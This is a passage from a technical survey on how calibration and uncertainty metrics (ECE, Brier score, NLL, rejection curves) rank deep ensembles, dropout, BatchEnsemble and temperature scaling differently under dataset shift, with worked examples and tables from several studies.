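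For example, a classifier has a confidence of 0.8 on every case and is right on 90% of the cases in one shifted set and 70% in another. Its ECE is 0.1 on each set. If the sets are equal in size, its pooled accuracy is 80% and its pooled ECE is zero. The Brier score for the event "the predicted class is right" is 0.10 on the first set, 0.22 on the second and their average, 0.16, on the pooled data. When the sets are pooled, the reliability term of the Brier score falls from 0.01 on each set to zero, and the uncertainty term rises from an average of 0.15 to 0.16.

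Pooling clean and corrupted images before computing ECE can reverse a comparison between models, because underconfidence on one set can cancel overconfidence on the other. An ensemble might be underconfident by 0.03 on clean images and overconfident by 0.05 on corrupted ones, while a single network is overconfident by 0.01 and 0.03. If the sets are equal in size and the gaps fall in the same bins, the ensemble has the worse average ECE (0.04 against 0.02) but the better pooled ECE (0.01 against 0.02).

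The pooled value is relevant to a user who receives cases in the same mix and can't tell which set each case came from. But a clinic whose images all come from one scanner needs the value for that scanner.

### Rejection curves on mixed data

Pooling data with different degrees of shift usually makes an accuracy-rejection curve steeper than the curves for the separate sets. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of clean images and 60% of corrupted ones, and gives every clean image a confidence of 0.9 and every corrupted one 0.6. The curve for each set is flat because all its images have the same confidence. On an equal mixture, rejecting the less confident half removes all the corrupted images and raises accuracy from 77.5% to 95%. The misclassification AUROC is 0.5 on each set but 0.75 on the mixture.

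Recognising corrupted images helps a system that receives both clean and corrupted ones. It does not help a clinic where every image is shifted, so evaluations should show the curve for the mixture alongside the separate curves for each kind.

In their newsgroup experiment, Ovadia and colleagues plotted accuracy against a confidence threshold for mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar texts, and deep ensembles clearly did best. The researchers attribute this to the fact that only the ensembles had consistently more spread-out probabilities on the unfamiliar texts. The plots are therefore evidence that the ensembles recognised unfamiliar texts, but not that they ranked their errors better within either set.

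### Whether rankings carry over to shifted data

An engineer often has to choose a method using unshifted data and hope that the ranking holds under shift. Kendall's τ measures how well the rankings on unshifted and shifted data agree. It is the share of pairs of methods that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

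In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 image encoders, most of them trained on satellite or ordinary photographs. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its output for each of four sets of satellite and aerial images. They then corrupted the test images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities, averaged each metric over the four sets and compared the rankings.

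| Rankings compared, under cloud | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images and at severity 3 | 0.39 |
| ECE on clean images and at severity 3 | 0.07 |
| ECE on clean images and at severity 5 | 0.04 |
| ECE at severity 3 and at severity 5 | 0.72 |

A τ of 0.07 means only 53% to 54% of pairs kept their order. Accuracy rankings were not always more stable. Under sensor noise, their τ was 0.05 at severity 3 and −0.13 at severity 5.

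These values are imprecise because there are only 16 encoders. If two rankings were unrelated, τ would fall between about −0.36 and 0.36 in 95% of cases. Lehmann and colleagues therefore rely on the decline of τ as severity increases, which they found for all three kinds of corruption. This is better evidence than any single value, but the three declines aren't fully independent because they involve the same encoders and the same ranking on clean data.

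Two features of ECE probably contribute to the low correlations. On clean images the average ECE was about 0.035, and the noise floor can be about that high on 1,000 images, roughly the size of three of the four test sets, so part of the clean ranking may be random. On severely corrupted images, nearly all the encoders were overconfident and average accuracy was low (15% under cloud), so ECE was close to mean confidence minus a small accuracy. Ranking the encoders by ECE was then mostly ranking them by confidence, which would also explain why the rankings at severities 3 and 5 agreed so well.

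Sharifdeen and colleagues studied natural shifts and ranked calibration methods instead of encoders. For each network, they ranked seven methods by ECE on images from the original source and again on images from another source. Across 30 comparisons of the two rankings, τ had a mean of −0.06 and a median of −0.05. Seventeen values were negative and 13 were positive, but none of the positive values was significant.

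The lack of significant results means little by itself. Seven methods form only 21 pairs, and τ must reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, so a moderate correlation would usually go undetected. The mean of the 30 values, −0.06, is more informative. Its standard error would be 0.06 if the values were independent and the rankings unrelated, but the values are not independent, because 24 of them start from the same set of retinal photographs. Even if the 30 values held only as much information as ten independent comparisons, the standard error would be 0.10, and a mean of −0.06 would be hard to reconcile with rankings that usually carry over well.

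The result also depends on the metric, since rankings by equal-count calibration error or by the largest gap in any bin carried over better between some of the retinal datasets. Sharifdeen and colleagues warn against attributing the failures to one cause, because the new sources differed in equipment, patients and disease prevalence at once.

Neither study shows how much an engineer loses by trusting the original ranking. Two methods in *MVC-Bench* had average ECEs of 4.44% and 4.45% on unshifted data with one network, and swapping their ranks would lower τ but make no practical difference. A more useful measure would be the difference, on the shifted data, between the ECE of the method that ranked first on the original data and the lowest ECE of any method.

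### Uncertainty in a comparison

Two methods tested on the same images tend to find the same ones difficult, so their scores rise and fall together from one sample to another. A paired bootstrap makes use of this:

1. Draw as many images as the test set contains, with replacement.
2. Compute both methods' scores on the drawn images and record the difference.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

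If each method's loss per image has a standard deviation of 1 and the two losses have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their means on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.0045. Treating the two results as independent would give 0.014. The procedure suits NLL and the Brier score, but the repeated images add bias to ECE, as described earlier.

Corrupted benchmarks reuse each photograph many times. Applying 80 corruptions to 10,000 photographs produces 800,000 images, but if the losses on two versions of a photograph have a correlation of 0.5, the average loss is only about as precise as it would be with 20,000 independent images. Confidence intervals that treated all 800,000 images as independent would be more than six times too narrow. Resampling the original photographs and keeping all versions of each one together accounts for this correlation.

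That interval still applies only to the listed corruptions. To generalise to new ones, a researcher has to resample the types of corruption as well, and 16 types are too few for a precise conclusion. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, used two-way resampling to study language models that grade answers and state how likely each answer is to be correct. For each of eight graders, they fitted a recalibration curve on one of eight kinds of task and tested it on another, which gave 448 combinations. They asked whether the difference in accuracy between the two tasks predicted how well the transferred curve performed. The correlation was 0.25, with a p-value of about 0.0005 from a permutation test, but the 95% interval from resampling graders and tasks ran from −0.09 to 0.55. The correlation fell to 0.09 on answers from a second model, which supports relying on the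 interval rather than the p-value.

Resampling test cases also leaves the trained networks fixed, so it can't show whether a method would still score better after retraining. Sharifdeen and colleagues trained each network from three random seeds, and the standard deviation of ECE across seeds was 0.25 percentage points for one network and 2.49 for another. Their new penalty beat the unmodified baseline by an average of 0.82 points. This average was the same on unshifted and shifted data, but the 12 differences being averaged ranged from −2.9 to 3.9 points on unshifted data and from −8.3 to 13.6 under shift. Repeating a deep ensemble means training all its members again, so five repetitions of a five-member ensemble require 25 networks.

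### Scoring without target labels

All these comparisons need labels for the shifted cases. Without labels, no method can guarantee a correct score unless it makes assumptions about the shift. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a target population in which all the inputs are identical and the event has a probability of either 1/4 or 3/4. The unlabelled data look the same either way, so a forecaster must state the same probability in both situations, and that probability will be wrong by at least 1/4 in one of them.

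*A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) describes the two usual assumptions, covariate shift and label shift. Under covariate shift, the average loss on the target data equals a weighted average on labelled source data:

E_target[loss] = E_source[w(x) · loss], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

The weight w(x) is how many times as common the input x is in the target data as in the source data. Weighting each source case's loss by w(x) works for NLL, the Brier score and any other loss computed case by case. For ECE and accuracy-rejection curves, each source case can be counted w(x) times in its bin or in the ranking. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves the corresponding result for a calibration loss.

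The weights are unknown, but unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate them. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) does this with a second classifier that learns to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it gives x a probability c(x) of coming from the target data, and a share ρ of its training inputs did, then

w(x) = ((1 − ρ)/ρ) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

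Large weights make the estimate noisy. A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If 990 source cases have a weight of 0.5 and ten have a weight of 50.5, the effective sample size of the 1,000 cases is about 39.

The source data must also contain every kind of input found in the target data. Clean photographs never look like heavily noisy ones, so no weighting of clean test images can estimate the score on severely corrupted images. A change in the ages of a clinic's patients is more likely to leave enough overlap between the source and target data.

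Afrin and Shihab tested how much overlap matters when weights are used to fit recalibration curves. In an artificial shift with ample overlap, estimated weights lowered the Brier score on the target data from 0.324 to 0.256, about the same as with exact weights. Between real tasks, the second classifier could usually tell the two sets of questions apart perfectly, and the Brier score was 0.362 with or without weighting. Yet the typical effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. A classifier that separates two sets perfectly can give all the source cases similarly tiny weights, which become nearly equal after rescaling. A high effective sample size therefore doesn't prove overlap, and a study should also report how well the second classifier separates the sets.

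Under label shift, the weight depends on the class: w(y) = q(y)/p(y). Every class must therefore occur in the source data, as *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) states. In the earlier hospital example, disease prevalence falls from 30% to 5%, so each sick patient in the hospital's data gets a weight of 0.17 and each healthy patient gets 1.36. The weighted Brier score is 0.11, which is the correct value for the clinic.

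The clinic can estimate its prevalence without labels. If a classifier flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and it flags 13.5% of the clinic's patients, the prevalence must be 5%. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) uses estimated weights of this kind to approximate the accuracy at each level of confidence, which can't be measured directly without labels.

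The estimate is wrong if sick patients at the clinic also have milder disease than those at the hospital, and unlabelled data may not reveal this. When Afrin and Shihab created a pure label shift, a correction based on estimated class frequencies lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. Between real tasks, the same correction worsened the score by 0.023 on average, although the interval included zero.

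Labelling a random sample of the target cases avoids these assumptions. If the Brier penalties have a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean of 225 has a standard error of 0.02.

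## Where the metrics rank ensembles and alternatives differently

Models A, B and C of the worked example predict the same class for every case and differ only in confidence. Together, the scores from the earlier sections produce five of the six possible rankings of these models. The Brier score below uses the one-probability form.

| Score | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% | tie |
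| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.177 | 0.177 | B, C, A |
| NLL | 0.611 | 0.513 | 0.692 | B, A, C |
| NLL at the best temperature | 0.611 | 0.463 | 0.438 | C, B, A |
| ECE | 0 | 0.145 | 0.150 | A, B, C |
| ECE at the best temperature | 0 | 0.104 | 0.056 | A, C, B |
| AURC | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.120 | B and C, A |
| AUGRC | 0.150 | 0.085 | 0.085 | B and C, A |
| Misclassification AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 | B and C, A |

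Four properties account for the differences:

- Resolution: A is last on the Brier score but first on ECE, which ignores resolution.
- Confident errors: C beats A on the Brier score but loses to it on NLL.
- Scale of the logits: C overtakes B once each model has its best temperature.
- Order of the cases: B and C tie on the last three scores because both rank the cases in the same way.

In published tables, a reader has to infer which of these properties caused a reversal.

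### Corrupted ImageNet in the 2019 benchmark

The networks that Ovadia and colleagues tested are now old, and their results are history, not evidence about current models. Their tables are still useful here because they give three scores for every method on the same shifted data. These are the medians over the corrupted versions of ImageNet:

| Method | Brier score | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
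| Single network | 0.733 | 2.912 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.726 | 2.837 | 0.072 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.667 | 2.446 | 0.032 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.754 | 3.046 | 0.043 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.723 | 2.858 | 0.071 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.766 | 3.504 | 0.106 |

The deep ensemble scores best on all three metrics. Dropout ranks second on ECE but fifth on both proper scores (Brier score and NLL), behind even the unmodified single network. The same split appears at the other two quartiles. At the third quartile, for example, dropout has a better ECE than the single network (0.109 against 0.164) but a worse Brier score (0.922 against 0.914) and NLL (4.567 against 4.305).

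Dropout's Brier score is probably worse because of lower resolution. Miscalibration in the top class adds at least the square of the true calibration error to the Brier score, or about 0.010 for the single network and 0.002 for dropout. Dropout's better calibration should therefore have improved its score by roughly 0.01, but the score is 0.021 worse. Dropout must have lost about 0.03 elsewhere, through lower accuracy or less informative probabilities. This arithmetic is rough because the squares are minimum amounts and the medians of the two scores can come from different corruptions.

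Sampling noise is too small to explain the difference between the two methods on either metric. On 50,000 images, the noise floor of ECE is below 0.01, and the methods' ECEs differ by 0.059. If the Brier penalties have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two mean scores has a standard error of about 0.003, even if the scores aren't paired by image. But the tables don't report variation between training runs, so we can't tell from them whether a retrained dropout network would also do worse.

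On ImageNet, dropout has better ECE than temperature scaling and the last-layer methods, but temperature scaling and last-layer dropout have better Brier scores and NLLs than full dropout at all three quartiles. Ovadia and colleagues' conclusion that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling and the last-layer methods therefore doesn't hold there for Brier score or NLL. An engineer who wanted good probabilities for all 1,000 classes would have chosen a different method from one who looked only at ECE.

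### Corrupted CIFAR-10

| Method | Brier score | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 1.120 | 0.127 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.871 | 0.049 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.653 | 0.037 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.771 | 0.034 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.823 | 0.064 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 1.086 | 0.136 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 | 1.158 | 0.135 |

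The two proper scores rank the seven methods in the same order by median. The reversed labels on the NLL quartiles don't affect the medians. ECE reverses the order of four pairs, and in one of them dropout scores slightly better than the deep ensemble.

That lead of 0.003 is too small to trust. Suppose a classifier is 75% accurate on 10,000 images, has a true calibration error of 0.035, and its predictions fill 15 bins equally. If the error is the same in every bin, the measured ECE is almost unbiased. If a quarter of the bins hold all the error, the measured ECE is about 0.010 too high on average. Two methods that spread their miscalibration differently could swap ranks because of this bias alone. The ensemble's lead of 0.050 on the Brier score is about seven times the standard error of an unpaired difference, using the same assumed standard deviation as before.

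Whether the metrics rank two methods differently can also depend on the strength of the shift, as it does for variational inference and temperature scaling. At the median, variational inference has a better Brier score and NLL than temperature scaling but a worse ECE. At the first quartile, which reflects mild corruption, temperature scaling is better on all three metrics, with a Brier score of 0.227 against 0.250. At the third quartile, variational inference has a clearly better Brier score, 0.604 against 0.670, but its ECE is still slightly worse.

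### Advertisements with scrambled categories

| Method | Brier score | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.385 | 0.788 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.391 | 0.829 | 0.113 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.366 | 0.552 | 0.100 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.373 | 0.577 | 0.085 |
| Variational inference | 0.512 | 7.479 | 0.254 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.379 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.396 | 0.633 | 0.127 |

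On Criteo, the single network and the deep ensemble differ by only 0.003 in ECE. Sampling noise should be negligible on a dataset of this size, but the gap could still disappear on retraining. The ensemble's NLL is 30% lower, while its Brier score is only 5% lower. This suggests that the single network made some very confident errors, which averaging ten networks made less confident.

Confident errors probably also explain the clearest case in which the two proper scores rank methods differently. Last-layer variational inference has a worse Brier score and ECE than the single network but a much better NLL, 0.633 against 0.788, and each difference has the same direction at the other two quartiles. Ovadia and colleagues write that this method generally did not improve on the single network, but it did improve NLL, and a user who acts only on very small or very large click probabilities might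 have preferred it.

The ensemble also ranks differently on two measures of calibration. It had the best reliability term of the Brier score over most of the range of shift, but its ECE ranked only in the middle, and dropout had the best. One possible reason is that the reliability term squares the gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, while ECE uses their absolute values.

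The other possible reason applies only to problems with two classes. Suppose a network predicts a click probability of 0.3 for some advertisements and 0.7 for an equal number of others, and the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.6. The network overstates the chance of a click by 0.1 in both groups. But its confidence in the class it predicts is 0.7 in both groups, so they fall in the same bin. Its prediction is "no click" for the first group, which is right 80% of the time, and "click" for the second, which is right 60% of the time. The average accuracy in the bin is 70%, which matches the confidence, so ECE is zero.

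### How often the three scores disagree

The three tables contain 57 pairs of methods. The median NLL, Brier score and ECE all favor the same method in 43 of them. ECE differs from both proper scores in ten pairs, NLL differs from the Brier score and ECE in three, and the Brier score is never the only one to differ. The remaining pair is tied on ECE.

Five of the ten contradictions that involve ECE are slight, with a difference of less than 0.01, as is one of the three that involve NLL, with a difference of less than 1%. Dropout on ImageNet accounts for three of the five larger ECE contradictions, so they are hardly independent evidence. Still, replacing the Brier score with NLL seldom changed a ranking in this benchmark, while replacing either with ECE changed about one in five.

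### Variational inference on rotated digits

Ovadia and colleagues also trained small convolutional networks (LeNet) on MNIST and tested them on digits rotated or shifted sideways. Variational inference had the worst accuracy on clean digits, so choosing a method by clean accuracy would have ruled it out. Under strong shift, however, it had the best Brier score by a wide margin, even though the methods were hard to tell apart by accuracy.

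Accuracy was similar, so most of the advantage must come from the probabilities. Variational inference had the lowest overall confidence and the highest accuracy among its confident predictions. Both could partly reflect the scale of its logits. Temperature scaling fitted on clean digits did not have the same effect, and only the unmodified network had a worse Brier score under shift than temperature scaling did.

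The result did not hold on the larger datasets. Variational inference ranked in the middle on CIFAR-10 and failed to train properly on Criteo, and Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet. They warn that the methods' ranking on MNIST doesn't reflect their ranking on other datasets.

### BatchEnsemble on corrupted images

Two papers from 2026 compare BatchEnsemble with deep ensembles and dropout, and they reach opposite conclusions. Zamyatin and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs and tested them on images corrupted at the highest severity. The table gives means over five random seeds with 95% intervals.

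| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.558 ± 0.008 | 2.545 ± 0.142 | 0.323 ± 0.014 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.578 ± 0.002 | 2.054 ± 0.084 | 0.251 ± 0.009 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.575 ± 0.006 | 1.682 ± 0.045 | 0.206 ± 0.009 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.547 ± 0.015 | 2.357 ± 0.164 | 0.308 ± 0.012 |

Dropout and the deep ensemble tie on accuracy, but the ensemble is clearly better on NLL and ECE. BatchEnsemble is slightly less accurate than the single network and slightly better on NLL and ECE. The intervals overlap on all three metrics, so this apparent reversal is weak evidence of a real difference, and the results suggest that BatchEnsemble and the single network perform alike.

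At such high ECEs, the networks are probably overconfident in every bin, so their mean confidence would equal accuracy plus ECE, which is 0.88 for the single network, 0.83 for dropout and 0.78 for the ensemble. The ensemble's advantage over dropout on ECE would then come entirely from lower confidence. Zamyatin and colleagues did not use temperature scaling, so we can't tell from their table how much of the ensemble's lead on NLL would remain if dropout's confidence were lowered too. A temperature fitted on clean images might have lowered dropout's confidence and left the ensemble's almost unchanged, since dropout's ECE on those images was 0.021 and the ensemble's was 0.007.

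They also measured how well the entropy or disagreement in the predictions of CIFAR-10 classifiers can reveal photographs of house numbers, a class of input that the networks had never seen:

| Method | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.893 | 0.938 | 0.318 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.884 | 0.932 | 0.324 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.199 |
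| BatchEnsemble | 0.888 | 0.932 | 0.297 |

The ensemble leads on all three. Dropout's predictions on the house numbers had a higher average entropy than the single network's (0.608 against 0.480), but dropout was no better at detecting the house numbers. Its entropy on familiar images was also higher (0.120 against 0.073), and detection depends on how well entropy separates familiar images from house numbers.

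### BatchEnsemble on tables and time series

In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) compared the same four methods on data without images. For tabular data, they created shift by moving every case in the top or bottom 2.5% of either of two influential features from the training set to the test set. If the features are independent, such extreme cases make up 9.75% of the data, and so about half of a test set that holds 20% of it. The ensembles had ten members, and the networks had two hidden layers of 32 units.

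The paper plots its scores with standard errors over five runs and counts overlapping ranges as ties. On Adult, a census dataset of 48,842 people, BatchEnsemble was best under shift on accuracy, NLL, the Brier score and ECE, followed by the deep ensemble and dropout on the uncertainty scores. BatchEnsemble was also the most accurate on unshifted data, however many of the least certain cases were removed, and the pattern was similar under shift. On Phoneme, a set of vowel sounds, all the methods tied on accuracy, but BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble were best on the Brier score and ECE.

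The metrics rank the methods differently on the breast cancer dataset. BatchEnsemble had the best NLL and tied with the deep ensemble on the Brier score, while all four methods tied on accuracy and ECE. But the dataset has only 569 patients, so the test set has about 114. With so few cases, methods can tie on ECE even if their calibration differs greatly, and a lead on NLL can depend on one or two confident errors.

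The metrics' rankings differ much more in a regression task, predicting California house prices. The networks output a mean and a variance, NLL uses the corresponding normal density, and calibration compares the share of prices inside each prediction interval with the share the interval should contain. Under shift, the deep ensemble had the best NLL, closely followed by BatchEnsemble. The single network had the best calibration, although its root-mean-square error was about 0.54, three times that of the two ensembles (0.18).

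Interval calibration counts each miss once, however far the price is from the interval, so it probably hides a few enormous errors. The single network understated its variance, giving an average of 0.044 when its mean squared error was about 0.29. The deep ensemble overstated its variance, with an average of 0.417 and a mean squared error of about 0.03. NLL, which accounts for the size of each miss, favoured the ensemble. It similarly penalises a classifier for errors made with extreme confidence.

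Blørstad and colleagues added no artificial shift to the time series, but they trained on earlier data and tested on later data. On monthly electricity production, dropout had the worst NLL of the four methods but was about as well calibrated as the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble had the best NLL on both electricity production and daily temperatures in Melbourne, but the deep ensemble was better calibrated on the temperature data.

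The choice of metric can't explain why the two papers disagree about BatchEnsemble. In one, it trails the deep ensemble on accuracy, NLL and ECE for corrupted images, but in the other, by Blørstad and colleagues, it leads or ties on every classification score reported under shift. Blørstad and colleagues suggest that weight sharing in convolutional networks keeps the members from becoming diverse, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain why Zamyatin and colleagues found near-identical members in a network without convolutions.

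### Natural shifts in photographs and medical images

Roschewitz and colleagues compared single networks and ensembles on eight tasks using ECE and the Brier score. Each ensemble combined three networks drawn at random from those they had already trained, so its members could have different architectures, unlike those of an ordinary deep ensemble. Under shift, the ensembles did better than the average of their members on both scores, with and without recalibration. The gain was more striking on the Brier score, which also reflects the ensembles' higher accuracy. Networks that started from large pretrained models also did better on both scores than networks trained from scratch.

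ECE and the Brier score ranked the same method first on slightly different numbers of tasks when Roschewitz and colleagues compared ways of training a single network. That method combines label smoothing with a penalty on low-entropy predictions, both of which discourage high confidence. Without later recalibration, it had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On two of the photograph tasks, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, was similar for all the training methods, so the gains came mainly from the probabilities. Recalibrating the networks largely removed the method's advantage over ordinary training.

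Temperature-scaling each ensemble member before averaging gave lower ECE under shift, while scaling the average gave lower ECE on unshifted data in five of the eight tasks. Rahaman and Thiery found that averaging calibrated members produces underconfidence, which may explain the difference. The lower confidence is an error on unshifted data, but it offsets some of the overconfidence that shift produces.

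Roschewitz and colleagues tested another recalibration method, in which they added unrelated photographs of textures to the data used to fit the temperature and labelled each one with equal probabilities for every class. This improved both ECE and the Brier score for single networks under shift, but it often made ECE worse for ensembles, especially on unshifted data. A plausible reason is that averaging had already lowered the ensembles' confidence, and adding the textures lowered it too far.

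Small differences in ECE should be interpreted cautiously in this study too. Its test sets range from 498 mammograms taken on one scanner to more than 100,000 on another. On the smallest set, the noise floor could be about 0.06 at 70% accuracy, and averaging over six architectures doesn't lower it.

### Ensembles against single networks of similar accuracy

All these comparisons are between an ensemble and networks like its own members, which are usually less accurate than the ensemble. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues asked instead whether an ensemble does better under shift than a single network with the same score on unshifted data (*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, 2022). They plotted shifted against unshifted scores for hundreds of image classifiers and checked whether ensembles departed from the trend for single networks.

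Error rate, NLL, the Brier score and the root-mean-square calibration error did not rank ensembles and alternatives differently. In one matched pair, an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets and a single wider network both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of similar photographs. On CIFAR-10.1, the ensemble was 86.1% accurate and the wider network was 86.3% accurate.

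ECE was the exception on only one of three pairs of datasets, where ensembles had somewhat better ECE on CIFAR-10.1 than single networks with similar ECE on CIFAR-10. On the other two pairs, ensembles and single networks overlapped heavily. Abe and colleagues found little correlation between single networks' ECE on unshifted and shifted data, so there was no clear trend to compare ensembles against. They therefore based their conclusion about calibration on the root-mean-square error.

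On ImageNet, a straight line fitted to unshifted scores explained 99% of the variance in shifted NLL and Brier scores, but only 11% of the variance in shifted calibration error. The finding that ensembles have no special robustness is therefore well supported for the overall quality of predicted probabilities, but much less so for calibration on ImageNet.

Ovadia and colleagues had tried a related control, doubling the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks, and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong shift. The two results are compatible, because doubling the filters may not have raised a network's unshifted score to the ensemble's level. Abe and colleagues also agree that ensembles beat their own members under shift, and dispute only that this advantage is unique to ensembles.

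### Conclusions that depend on the metric

Some conclusions hold on every classification score that the study reports for the data in question:

| Conclusion | Shifted data | Scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble beats a single network | Corrupted ImageNet and CIFAR-10 | Brier, NLL, ECE | Ovadia and colleagues |
| Deep ensemble beats temperature scaling | Corrupted ImageNet and CIFAR-10, Criteo | Brier, NLL, ECE | Ovadia and colleagues |
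| Deep ensemble beats BatchEnsemble | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, NLL, ECE | Zamyatin and colleagues |
| BatchEnsemble beats deep ensemble | Adult | Accuracy, Brier, NLL, ECE | Blørstad and colleagues |
| Ensemble beats its average member | Eight natural-shift tasks | Brier, ECE | Roschewitz and colleagues |

Others need the score in the sentence to be true:

| First method against second | First method ahead | Level | First method behind |
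|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout against single network, ImageNet | ECE | | Brier, NLL |
| Deep ensemble against single network, Criteo | Brier, NLL | ECE | |
| Deep ensemble against dropout, CIFAR-10 (2019) | Brier, NLL | ECE | |
| Deep ensemble against dropout, CIFAR-10 (2026) | NLL, ECE | Accuracy | |
| Last-layer variational inference against single network, Criteo | NLL | | Brier, ECE |
| Deep ensemble against single network, California house prices | NLL, squared error | | Interval calibration |

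None of these studies refitted every method's temperature on labelled shifted data, so neither table could have shown a reversal like the one between models B and C. This omission matters most for the deep ensemble's lead over single networks on unscaled NLL, because part of that lead may come from lower confidence alone.
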